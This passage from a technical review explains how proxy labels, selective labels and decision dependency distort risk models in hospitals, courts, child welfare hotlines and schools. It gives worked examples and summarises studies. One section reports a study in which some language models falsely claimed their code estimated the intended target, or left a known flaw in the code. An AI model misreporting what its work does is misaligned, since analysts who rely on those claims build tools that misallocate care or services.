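Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while that group's share of total costs fell by 4.4 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the programme's purpose. The manufacturer had a reason to choose costs, since one of the programme's aims was to save money.

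Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, close to the 18.3% that would have resulted from picking patients at random at each score level. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the single-hospital result by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in these data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of cost and health reduced this excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. When the study appeared, the researchers were working with the company, unpaid, and hoped to see the changes in a later version of the tool. The 84% comes from re-scoring old records, so it does not show that any patient received different care.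 Neither dataset covers uninsured people, whose costs may be an even worse guide to illness.

Later researchers have used the case mainly to test methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much data a neural network needs to learn the patterns in each racial group's records. If the amounts differ between the high-risk patients of each race, the label that defines high risk may be selecting different kinds of patients. In a sample of 1,024 patients, the amounts differed significantly when total costs defined high risk, but not when chronic conditions did. The test reproduced a known result. The method also measures only whether the selected groups resemble each other, which they could do even if the label were equally poor for both.

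### Arrest as a measure of offending

Unlike the hospital, which had records of illness as well as cost, courts have no records of undiscovered offences. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that studies of risk tools often measure reoffending by re-arrest or new conviction, although many crimes never reach the police. It adds that the gap between recorded and actual crime can vary with local police resources.

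Arrest records fairly clearly overstate how often Black Americans commit drug offences compared with white Americans. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Researchers have therefore often tested risk tools against arrests for violence, reasoning that police have less discretion over serious crimes.

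Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined whether this trust in arrests for violent crimes is justified. They used about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender whose race the police recorded as Black or white. They calculated how often incidents of each type of crime led to an arrest.

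| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

The gap is the reverse of the one for drugs, and much of it comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

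Arrest rates are lower where more offenders are Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Differences in how departments record crimes could also contribute. When the researchers used regression to isolate the effect of an offender's race, the size and even the sign of the estimate changed with the subset of crimes they examined, so they conclude that no single figure for the effect of race is reliable.

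A tool trained on all of Tennessee's re-arrests would tend to underestimate reoffending among people like those in Memphis, most of whom are Black. A tool trained mainly on drug arrests would tend to overestimate it. Arrest data therefore do not always exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose, and violent arrests are not a neutral measure either. The errors also depend on the type of crime. Because few rapes lead to an arrest, someone likely to commit rape may get a lower score than someone equally likely to commit an assault. The same errors affect the attributes a tool uses, since most tools predict future arrests from previous ones.

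The study's 16 states may not represent the country, some departments may leave out incidents that led to no arrest, and the data include only crimes that police knew about. By one survey estimate, victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute the common claim that making a risk tool fairer makes it less accurate. They argue that accuracy here is measured against re-arrest, so some of the apparent loss may be a correction of biased labels. This is a good reason to doubt estimates of how much accuracy is lost, but it doesn't establish that a given adjustment brings scores closer to actual offending. Establishing that requires knowing which way the labels are wrong, which differs between drug crimes and assaults. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias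 in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed the research on racial differences in arrest and described several ways in which biased arrest records could bias a risk tool, but they found that few researchers have tried to measure how much bias results.

### When more information makes predictions worse

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that, under label bias, adding an attribute to a model can improve its predictions of the target variable while making its scores a worse guide to the construct. Developers can therefore do harm by giving a model every attribute they have, which they usually do on the theory that useful attributes improve its predictions and useless ones make no difference.

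Without addresses, the model would give everyone in Northside and Southside a score of 7.5%, the average recorded re-arrest rate. Adding addresses changes the scores to 10% in Northside and 5% in Southside, which fits the re-arrests better. But people in both neighbourhoods offend at the same rate, so all the new variation in the scores is error.

The general result compares two models of the target variable Y. One uses the attributes X, and the other uses X and an extra attribute Z. Write g for the second model's prediction. Adding Z changes the average squared error, measured against the construct Y\*, by

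E[Var(g | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(g, Y\* | X)]

The first term measures how much Z spreads out the scores of people who are alike on X, and it is never negative. The second term depends on whether people whose scores Z raises are more likely to offend than similar people whose scores it lowers. If they are not, the second term is zero or increases the error, and adding Z makes the predictions worse. In the example, the covariance is zero and the variance is 0.025², so the average squared error rises by 0.000625. Z can also make the predictions worse when it has a weak but real connection to offending, if the covariance is less than half the variance.

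The rule is easier to apply to a single attribute, Z, that enters the model linearly. The modeller checks whether Z rises or falls with the target variable and with the construct among people who are alike on the other attributes. If the two directions are opposite, or if Z has no relation to the construct, the modeller leaves Z out.

Living in a heavily policed area can be linked to more re-arrest but less reoffending among people with the same arrest record, and such reversals are more common than they sound. Suppose two people each have two past arrests. If police detect half of all offences where the first person lives and a quarter where the second lives, it would take about four offences on average for the first to be arrested twice and about eight for the second. The first person has probably offended less in the past and, if habits persist, will offend less in future. Yet the first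 person is more likely to be re-arrested, so a model trained on re-arrest raises that person's score when it should lower it.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. One model used age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Because nobody knows who actually reoffended, the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The model without location had the higher AUC for offending when they assumed that people in heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and record, but the model with location had the higher AUC when they assumed that such people offended substantially more. To justify using location, a court would therefore have to believe the second assumption, and the test cannot settle whether it is true.

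Their second test, on health care, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which included a measure of patients' need. They trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 attributes, including demographic details and past costs, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients. So a hospital that had only cost labels could still have reduced the problem by limiting its model to attributes that described current health.

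Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information generally does help when the labels contain only independent random error, so this is not a general argument for small models. But applying the rule requires knowing how an attribute relates to the construct, and the records lack that information. Developers therefore need a theory of how the labels came about, even if they only want to predict.

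### A causal map of proxy labels

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, provide a way to organise such a theory. They draw a diagram of the causal relationships among the recorded attributes, information that only the human decision-maker saw, the decision itself, the construct and the target variable. They use the diagram to derive five ways a label can mislead.

| Source of bias | Example |
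|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | A court records re-arrest instead of reoffending |
| Intervention effects | Tutoring kept some pupils in school, so the records understate their risk without it |
| Selective labels | A court cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released |
| Selection bias | A bank rarely lent to some kinds of applicant, so it has few repayment records for them |
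| Confounding | A call worker heard alarming details that are not in the database but bear on both the decision and the child's later safety |

Label bias, as described here, is a form of outcome measurement error, which can affect any prediction. The other four problems arise only where the decision influences the outcome or whether anyone observes it. This is usually the case in predictive optimisation, but not for a tool that estimates the calories in a meal.

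Several of these problems can affect the same label. Enrolling a patient in a care programme may raise costs while improving health, so the target variable (cost) rises as the construct (health need) falls. Obermeyer and colleagues had to check that the programme had not changed patients' health much before they could use later illness to judge the scores.

Guerdan and colleagues also divide model-building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how to estimate the construct from the available records. In the prediction step, they fit a model to that estimate. Testing the model on held-out records checks only the prediction step. Developers who train on re-arrest have still taken the measurement step, because they have assumed that re-arrest and reoffending are the same. Developers who use the expert-consistency method for child protection instead assume that call workers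 are right when many of them agree.

Of the 72 experiments on how people use algorithmic advice that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, 66 treated the recorded outcome as the true one, gave the person and the model the same information, and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes. Under those conditions, someone who overrides a correct prediction of the label has made a mistake. But a social worker may have good reason to override a score that predicts foster placement, because placement isn't what the worker is trying to prevent.

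### When no better label exists

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", and their case supports this where someone has already recorded a better outcome. But the better label can still have the same fault to a lesser degree. Patients who see doctors less often also receive fewer diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions may still understate illness among Black patients. Laboratory results are less prone to this problem, but they exist only for people who had the tests.

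The options for offending are weaker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample. The sample could guide the choice of attributes even if it were too small to train a model. Researchers have asked people about their offences, but mostly young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. A tool could also predict one type of crime at a time, as some domestic violence tools do, which at least avoids mixing crimes with very different arrest rates. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) propose estimating how much offending goes unobserved and using the estimate to quantify the bias in risk tools.

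Another approach is to ask how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a finding, as Fogliato and colleagues did in 2020 for the COMPAS dispute. Some people had argued that error rates differed between Black and white defendants only because their reoffending rates differed. The researchers supposed that white defendants had actually reoffended as often as the records showed for Black defendants, which would mean that another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught.

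The effect depends on what share of these hidden reoffenders COMPAS had flagged as high risk. In the records, COMPAS flagged 23% of white defendants who were not re-arrested and 52% of those who were. The racial gap in false alarms would narrow only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in missed reoffenders would narrow only if it had flagged more than 52%. Equal reoffending rates therefore could not have shrunk both gaps, and under most assumptions the true disparities were larger than the recorded ones.

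The main version of this analysis assumes that the records for Black defendants are accurate and that police never arrest an innocent person. The researchers made both assumptions for simplicity and show how to drop the first. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) repeats the analysis, assuming that every recorded reoffence is real, and warns that sensitivity analysis based on unrealistic assumptions can give false reassurance. This warning applies here because the 2021 study of violent arrests cites evidence that wrongful arrests may make up a considerable share of arrests, even for the most serious crimes. A court that cannot rule this out can still report its scores as estimates of re-arrest, but has no sound basis for calling them estimates of crime.

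## When earlier decisions hid or changed the outcomes in the data

Even a court that recorded every offence correctly could not know what the defendants it jailed would have done if released, so those defendants have no outcome labels. This is the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine who has a label. Banks have the same problem with loan applicants they rejected.

Another fault, decision dependency, arises when everyone has a recorded outcome but earlier decisions changed some of those outcomes. In the fictional school district, for example, extra lessons had lowered the recorded dropout rate of pupils who failed mathematics.

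Decision dependency is easier to overlook than missing labels, because an analyst can count missing labels but an altered label looks like any other. Which problem a system has can depend on its target variable. In Allegheny County, call workers "screen in" a report by opening an investigation and "screen out" the rest. A model that predicts foster placement has no labels for screened-out children. A model that predicts repeat reports has labels for every family, but investigations may have altered some of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a social worker's visit can reduce the risk to a child.

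### Asthma and pneumonia

In the standard example of decision dependency, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help decide whom to admit to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

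Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but those on the project thought the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma was probably real. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the episode, people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care, and this works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

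The networks had probably learned the same pattern. The team judged them too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. Removing the asthma error would not have been enough, because nobody knew what other patterns of this kind the networks contained (Caruana, 2017).

Some invented figures show how large the error could be. Suppose 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. The hospital gives 900 of them intensive care, and 5% (45) die. The other 100 get ordinary care, and 20% (20) die. Patients without asthma all get ordinary care, and 10% of them die. A model trained on these records predicts a 6.5% risk of death for asthma patients (65 deaths in 1,000) and 10% for everyone else. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, and a test on held-out records would confirm this. But a hospital that used the scores to ration intensive care would turn away the asthma patients first, even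 though 20% of them would die without it.

### From recorded risk to risk without treatment

The model estimated E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among people with attributes X. The hospital needed E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome the same people would have without intensive care. For asthma patients, E[Y | X] is 6.5% and E[Y(0) | X] is 20%.

Let T be 1 for people who received the intervention and 0 for the rest. The recorded risk is then a mixture:

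E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 1] + P(T = 0 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 0]

The model's risk ranking depends on how often earlier doctors intervened. If the hospital had given intensive care to only half of the asthma patients, their recorded mortality would have been 12.5%, and the model would have ranked them as higher risk than other patients instead of lower, even though their illness would have been the same.

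Nobody can observe Y(0) for a patient who received intensive care. Under certain assumptions, though, the untreated patients can stand in for the treated ones:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The last expression contains only recorded data. In practice, the analyst fits the model only to untreated people and then applies it to everyone. In the example, data from the 100 asthma patients who had ordinary care give the correct figure of 20%.

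The first equality requires ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded attributes, the decision to intervene must be unrelated to how they would have fared without the intervention. This holds if the records include everything that influenced both, but not if doctors acted on something relevant that nobody recorded. Suppose doctors could see which asthma patients were breathing comfortably, and gave only those patients ordinary care. Perhaps 8% of them would die, not 20%, and a model trained on patients who received ordinary care would again rank people with asthma as lower risk than everyone else. This error can't be detected from the data, because they don't show how the other asthma patients would have fared with ordinary care.

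The second equality requires consistency, meaning that an untreated person's recorded outcome is the one they would have under the policy of not intervening. It can fail when "untreated" covers different kinds of care, such as a bed on a ward and a prescription to take home. It also fails when one person's treatment affects another's outcome. Moving 900 more patients onto ordinary wards would leave nurses there with less time for each patient, so mortality might rise above 20%.

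The data must also have overlap, meaning that every kind of person the model will make predictions about had some chance of going untreated. A hospital that sent all its asthma patients to intensive care would have no untreated ones to learn from. The software would still produce a score for them, perhaps 10%, by extrapolating from other patients, but the output would not show that the score was a guess. Caruana observed that collecting the right data would be unethical, since doctors would have to withhold care from people they believed to be in danger.

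Overlap, the assumption that every case had a real chance of getting a label, is especially likely to fail in predictive optimisation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the usual corrections for selection bias rely on this assumption. But the people who decided which cases got labels were also trying to predict the outcome, so they may never have released the defendants they thought most dangerous. The law may also make some defendants ineligible for bail. The paper proposes using consistency among experts to fill part of the gap, with child protection as an example. For bail, this means assuming that defendants whom judges would consistently jail would have offended if released.

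### Screening calls about children

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) used records of more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline to measure the effect of decision dependency. Each record had over 1,000 attributes, including the call worker's ratings of risk and danger. They trained one model on all the calls and another only on those that workers had screened out. Both models predicted whether the county would receive another report about the child within six months.

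Three ways of testing the models gave three different answers.

| Test | What it compares the scores with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Recorded outcomes of all calls | The model trained on all calls looks better |
| Untreated only | Recorded outcomes of screened-out calls | The models look about equal |
| Doubly robust | Estimated outcomes of all calls without an investigation | The model trained on screened-out calls looks better |

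The wrong model does better on the ordinary test because the test data have the same fault as the training data. If an investigation prevented a second report, the test counts a high score for that family as a mistake. The test on screened-out calls avoids this, but leaves out the families that workers were most worried about.

The doubly robust test assigns every call an estimated outcome without investigation:

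s₀(x) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(x))] × (Y − s₀(x))

Here s₀(x) is the predicted chance of another report if nobody investigates, and π(x) is the chance that workers would investigate a call of this kind. For an investigated call, T is 1, so the formula gives just the prediction. For a screened-out call, it adds the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar calls that workers did investigate. If workers investigate three-quarters of such calls, each one they screened out counts four times. A family with a predicted risk of 0.3 that was reported again would get 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.1. This can't be a probability for one family, but the average over many families is a sound estimate if either s₀ or π is correct. The method still assumes ignorability, which Coston and colleagues consider plausible here because the records contain most of the information call workers use.

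They first tried the three tests on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the outcomes both with and without treatment. The treatment cut risk by 90%, so adverse outcomes occurred in 17% of the recorded cases but would have occurred in 40% without treatment. Using the ordinary test again led to the wrong model, and the doubly robust test gave the most accurate results.

The real hotline data had no such known truth, so Coston and colleagues used social workers' later decisions instead. Suppose the county had investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, which is close to its actual rate. The model trained on all calls would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in foster placement, barely better than choosing calls at random. The other model would have flagged 73% of those cases for investigation. Among investigated families, the first model predicted placement with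 an AUC of 0.48 and the second with an AUC of 0.62.

These comparisons assume that social workers judge risk competently, and an AUC of 0.62 is modest. But the error is in the direction the theory predicts. The model trained on all calls gave low scores to families whom the county's services had helped, and a county that relied on it might have stopped helping them. Correcting this error does not make repeat reports a better proxy for harm.

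Decision dependency can also distort checks for fairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose 20 of 50 boys and 20 of 50 girls would fail without a tutor, and a model flags exactly those 40 students. The 20 boys are tutored and pass, while the 20 girls fail. In the records, the model appears to have wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 boys who passed and none of the 30 girls who passed. An auditor would conclude that the model was biased against boys, even though it correctly predicted who would fail without a tutor.

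Something similar happened with the hotline data. Workers were more likely to investigate reports about Black families, so the model trained on screened-out calls looked miscalibrated by race in the ordinary test but not in the doubly robust test. Coston and colleagues also proved that equal results on recorded outcomes guarantee equal results on untreated outcomes only under conditions that will seldom hold. In their experiments, standard methods for making a model fairer on recorded outcomes could make it less fair on untreated outcomes.

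### Bail and the judges who disagree

The best-known attempt to overcome missing labels is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could improve on New York City's bail judges. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk using data on released defendants. Comparing the model with the judges was harder, because it would release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knew whether those people would have returned to court.

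*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) recounts how the study partly solved this problem by comparing judges who differed in leniency and were assigned cases almost at random. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and simulate jailing the 10 that the model scores as riskiest. That leaves 80 people free, as many as the strict judge released, and the researchers can compare how many in each group missed court. They don't need the missing outcomes, because someone in jail cannot fail to appear. In New York the model chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did. But the method cannot assess a policy more lenient than the most lenient judges, or the release of people whom every judge would jail.

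The study's headline figures came from a broader simulation that ranked all defendants by predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. They had to fill in outcomes for jailed defendants using those of released defendants with similar records, which relied on ignorability.

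Judges see defendants in person, and the records may not capture what they notice. Suppose following the model would mean releasing 100 jailed defendants with a 10% predicted risk of missing court, and jailing 100 released defendants, 40 of whom missed court. The expected gain is 30 fewer missed appearances. If the judges had noticed signs that the first group's true risk was 25%, the gain would be 15, and at 40% there would be no gain. The headline figures are therefore less secure than the comparison between judges. Some of the evidence against the judges, however, relies only on observed outcomes. They released nearly half of the defendants whose predicted risk was in the top 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

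*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* turns the comparison between judges into a formal method. It treats the assigned decision-maker as an "instrument", something that changes whether a label exists but has no other connection with the outcome. This assumption would fail if, say, lenient judges also gave clearer instructions about when to return to court. Another option is to collect the missing labels on purpose. A bank can approve a few applicants it would normally reject and see who repays, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing people it considers dangerous to improve its data.

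### How much the data reveal without the assumptions

An analyst who doubts ignorability can calculate a range instead of a single figure. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 of those released offend. Releasing everyone would have produced an offence rate of 7% if none of the 300 jailed defendants had offended, and 37% if all of them had. The analyst cannot narrow this range from the data.

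The accuracy of a risk tool is just as uncertain. If the tool was right about 595 of the 700 released defendants, its recorded accuracy is 85%, but its accuracy for all 1,000 could be anything from 59.5% to 89.5%.

Milder assumptions narrow the range. If the court assumes that jailed defendants were at least as likely to offend as released ones, but no more than twice as likely, the offence rate lies between 10% and 13%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops a general framework for designing and testing models when officials may have acted on information outside the records. According to the paper, the people being assessed can cause the same problem, because borrowers who turn down a loan also leave no repayment record, and the lender may never learn why they declined.

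Regulators often want to know whether another tool could do as well with less harm to a protected group. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that this can sometimes be determined from the data without any assumption about why outcomes are missing. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications in each of two groups, and fairness by the gap between the groups in how often the tool flags people. When the data show that a tool is not among the best available, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

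A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose a tool flags a type of defendant whom judges released 90% of the time, and 5% of those released offended. Even if every jailed defendant of this type would have offended if released, the overall rate would be only 14.5%, so the tool is wrong about at least 85% of them. If both groups contain such defendants, the court can stop flagging an equal share of each group. This reduces errors in both groups and leaves the gap between their flagging rates unchanged.

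The data often can't show whether the existing tool is among the best, because it would be under some possible pattern of missing outcomes. If ignorability and overlap hold, Liu, Molinari and Velez can estimate exactly which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable, and they can do the same for other measures. Their October 2026 draft leaves applications to real data for later, so it is unclear how often a court or bank could reach a firm conclusion without those assumptions.

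### Whether language models notice the problem

Analysts increasingly ask large language models (LLMs) to write the code for risk models, and may let the LLM choose between predicting E[Y | X] and E[Y(0) | X]. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested how 11 LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic handle this choice in three settings: screening child welfare calls, enrolling patients in extra care, and enrolling jobseekers in training. In each setting, the right target was E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention.

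In the basic request, Zhang and Coston described the data and asked for a predictive model to inform future decisions. In the child welfare version, they mentioned that screened-in families had received services such as counselling and home visits, but did not explain why this mattered. They added guidance in other versions, ranging from a plain description of how interventions might affect outcomes to a full specification of the target, the ignorability assumption and the procedure. They sent each version to each model 30 times and counted how often the code used an acceptable method, such as training only on untreated people.

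| Setting | Older models, basic request | Newer models, basic request | Older models, with plain description | Newer models, with plain description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

The plain description was enough for the newer models, which were available in September 2026 and included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With the full specification, even the older models reached 99% or 100%. Success without guidance was inconsistent. Claude Fable 5.1 chose an acceptable method in all 30 job training responses but in only 7 of 30 for child welfare. Zhang and Coston suspect the job training data helped because economists have long used them to teach and test causal methods, so they may have appeared in the models' training data.

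The 2% figure for health care makes the problem look worse than it is. Only about 0.9% of the patient records involved enrolment in the care programme, so including those patients would change most predictions very little, though it could matter for the sickest. In the child welfare data, about half of the families had been screened in, so leaving them out could seriously distort the scores.

Many responses described the problem but left it in the code. With the basic request, this happened in 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses, 40% of those for health care and 14% of those for job training. The code in one job training response trained a model on everyone's recorded earnings, and the response warned that the model "does not estimate earnings without training". Of the 86 child welfare responses with this mismatch, 63 included a similar warning. An analyst who reads the warning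 can ask for different code, but one who runs the code without reading the explanation gets a model trained on the wrong target.

False reassurance was rarer. When given a plain description of the setting, the older models made misleading claims in 8.1% of their responses, nearly always that the code estimated the intended target when it did not. The newer models did so in 0.15%. Zhang and Coston used another language model to score the responses, and its judgements of the code almost always matched an author's. They didn't run the code or observe analysts using it, but they cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. Many analysts might therefore accept a language model's choice of target as well.

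Even acceptable code estimates the right quantity only if ignorability and overlap hold. Almost all the models trained on untreated cases when instructed to, but only 2.4% of the older models' acceptable responses and 21.1% of the newer models' mentioned any assumption behind the method. So an analyst could receive sound code for the hotline without learning that its scores may be wrong if call workers acted on something they heard but never recorded.

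## Why the people at highest risk may not be those a decision helps most

Suppose the fictional school district has fixed every fault described so far. Its records count dropouts correctly, and its model estimates each pupil's risk of dropping out if they get no tutor. The district could still give its 100 tutoring places to the wrong pupils, because a tutor may do little for a high-risk pupil.

In this year's intake, 100 pupils have an 80% risk of dropping out and another 100 have a 40% risk. The rest will almost certainly graduate. Most of the first group need to earn money or look after relatives, so tutoring would lower the group's risk by only 2 percentage points. Most of the second group are failing mathematics, and tutoring would lower their risk by 20 points. Ranking pupils by risk would give all 100 tutoring places to the first group and prevent 2 expected dropouts, while ranking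 them by how much tutoring would help would give the places to the second group and prevent 20. Even a lottery among the 200 pupils would prevent about 11.

The reduction in risk is the treatment effect. If Y(0) is a pupil's outcome without a tutor and Y(1) the outcome with one, the average effect for pupils with attributes X is

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

A risk model estimates only E[Y(0) | X], the risk of dropping out without tutoring. The effect of tutoring equals that risk multiplied by the share of it that tutoring removes, which is 2.5% in the first group and 50% in the second. If the share were the same for every pupil, ranking by risk and ranking by effect would give the same order. So a district that ranks by risk to prevent the most dropouts is assuming that the share doesn't fall much as risk rises, and the risk model doesn't test this assumption.

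### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, gave the best-known argument that prediction is often sufficient for making a decision. They imagine one policymaker who faces a drought and needs to know whether rain dances cause rain before deciding whether to pay for one. Another sees clouds and needs to know only how likely rain is to decide whether to take an umbrella to work.

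1. The value of some decisions depends on an outcome that nobody knows yet. An umbrella is useful only if it rains.
2. The decision does not change that outcome. Umbrellas have no effect on the weather.
3. The decision-maker already knows what the decision is worth for each possible outcome.
4. An accurate prediction of the outcome is then all that is missing, and it doesn't matter whether the model's weights describe causes.
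5. Many important policy decisions are of this kind.

In symbols, let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff has two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first part is the direct value of the decision, which depends on Y, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The second is the value that comes from changing Y, so estimating it requires causal knowledge. The second part is zero for an umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains, while the first part is zero for a rain dance because its only value would come from causing rain.

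The fifth premise is the weakest. Kleinberg and colleagues give as examples bail, lending, hiring teachers, health inspections and choosing high-risk young people for special programmes. But a programme for young people is meant to change what happens to them, so it violates the second premise. Wang and colleagues reply that few real decisions resemble carrying an umbrella. Their review found no case where the best intervention could be chosen without causal modelling, and many where causal modelling was clearly necessary, including some of the examples above.

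This reply is mostly right, but risk is a good guide for some decisions even though the second premise fails. Jail removes all of every defendant's risk of missing court, so ranking defendants by risk also ranks them by jail's effect on missed appearances. Liu and colleagues describe a less coercive example from Los Angeles County, where researchers predicted who would become homeless so that the county could offer them cash. If a large enough payment prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who receives it, the county needs to predict only who is at risk. Tutoring, counselling and job training seldom work so uniformly. Jail also harms defendants in ways that a score for missed appearances doesn't measure, so the third premise can fail even where the ranking is right.

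### Who should get a new hip

The main example in *Prediction Policy Problems* is hip and knee replacement for arthritis. The operation relieves pain for the rest of a patient's life, but recovery takes months, so it does little good for someone who soon dies. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tried to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused them, which would have violated the second premise.

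Their data covered 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, who had the operation in 2010. They fitted a model to two-thirds of the patients, using 3,305 attributes from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Of all patients, 4.2% died in the period, compared with 43.5% of the 1% the model rated riskiest. (The paper's text gives 56%, but the 43.5% in its table fits its other results.) If Medicare had given the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients of median risk, it would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million. It would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the period.

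Wang and colleagues object that the model predicts who will die, but not who will benefit. Patients recover at different speeds, and one who survives the year may still have had severe complications. The model also doesn't account for patients' preferences, and some would accept a high risk of dying for a chance of walking without pain. They add that nearly four patients would lose their place for every futile operation avoided. They concede that their objection would be weaker if Medicare used the model only to reconsider the 1% of patients at highest risk.

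The umbrella argument works for patients at very high risk of death. A patient who dies within months gains little from a new hip, however well the surgery went, so that risk limits the expected benefit. Among patients who will probably live, the risk of death is a much weaker guide to who would gain most. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this and checked whether riskier patients had more visits for joint pain, more physical therapy or more injections. They found no significant differences. But those records measure how much trouble a joint was causing before surgery, which may differ from how much surgery would improve it.

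Even in the riskiest 1%, more than half of the patients lived, so "futile" is a poor description of the group. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources*, an article on rationing during the Covid-19 pandemic, cites a much stricter standard, under which a treatment is futile if it was useless in the last 100 cases. A doctor can then be confident that no more than 3% of such patients would survive.

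### What happened when schools acted on risk

Wisconsin's dropout warning system shows that a good risk score can be weak evidence of whether a programme works. The scores rank pupils by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Perdomo and colleagues tested whether they also helped pupils by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just above and just below the cut-offs between the state's risk groups. These pupils have almost the same score, but only those on one side of a cut-off get the higher-risk label. If pupils with that label graduate more often, the label and the help it brings are the likely reason.

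Labelling a pupil high risk rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Labelling a pupil moderate risk rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it roughly equals the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles of graduation rates. The design also measures the effect only near the cut-offs, so we can't tell from it whether the pupils at the very highest risk would benefit more or less than others.

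Randomised trials of early warning systems elsewhere have found little more benefit. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which the US Department of Education had about half of 73 schools adopt such a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

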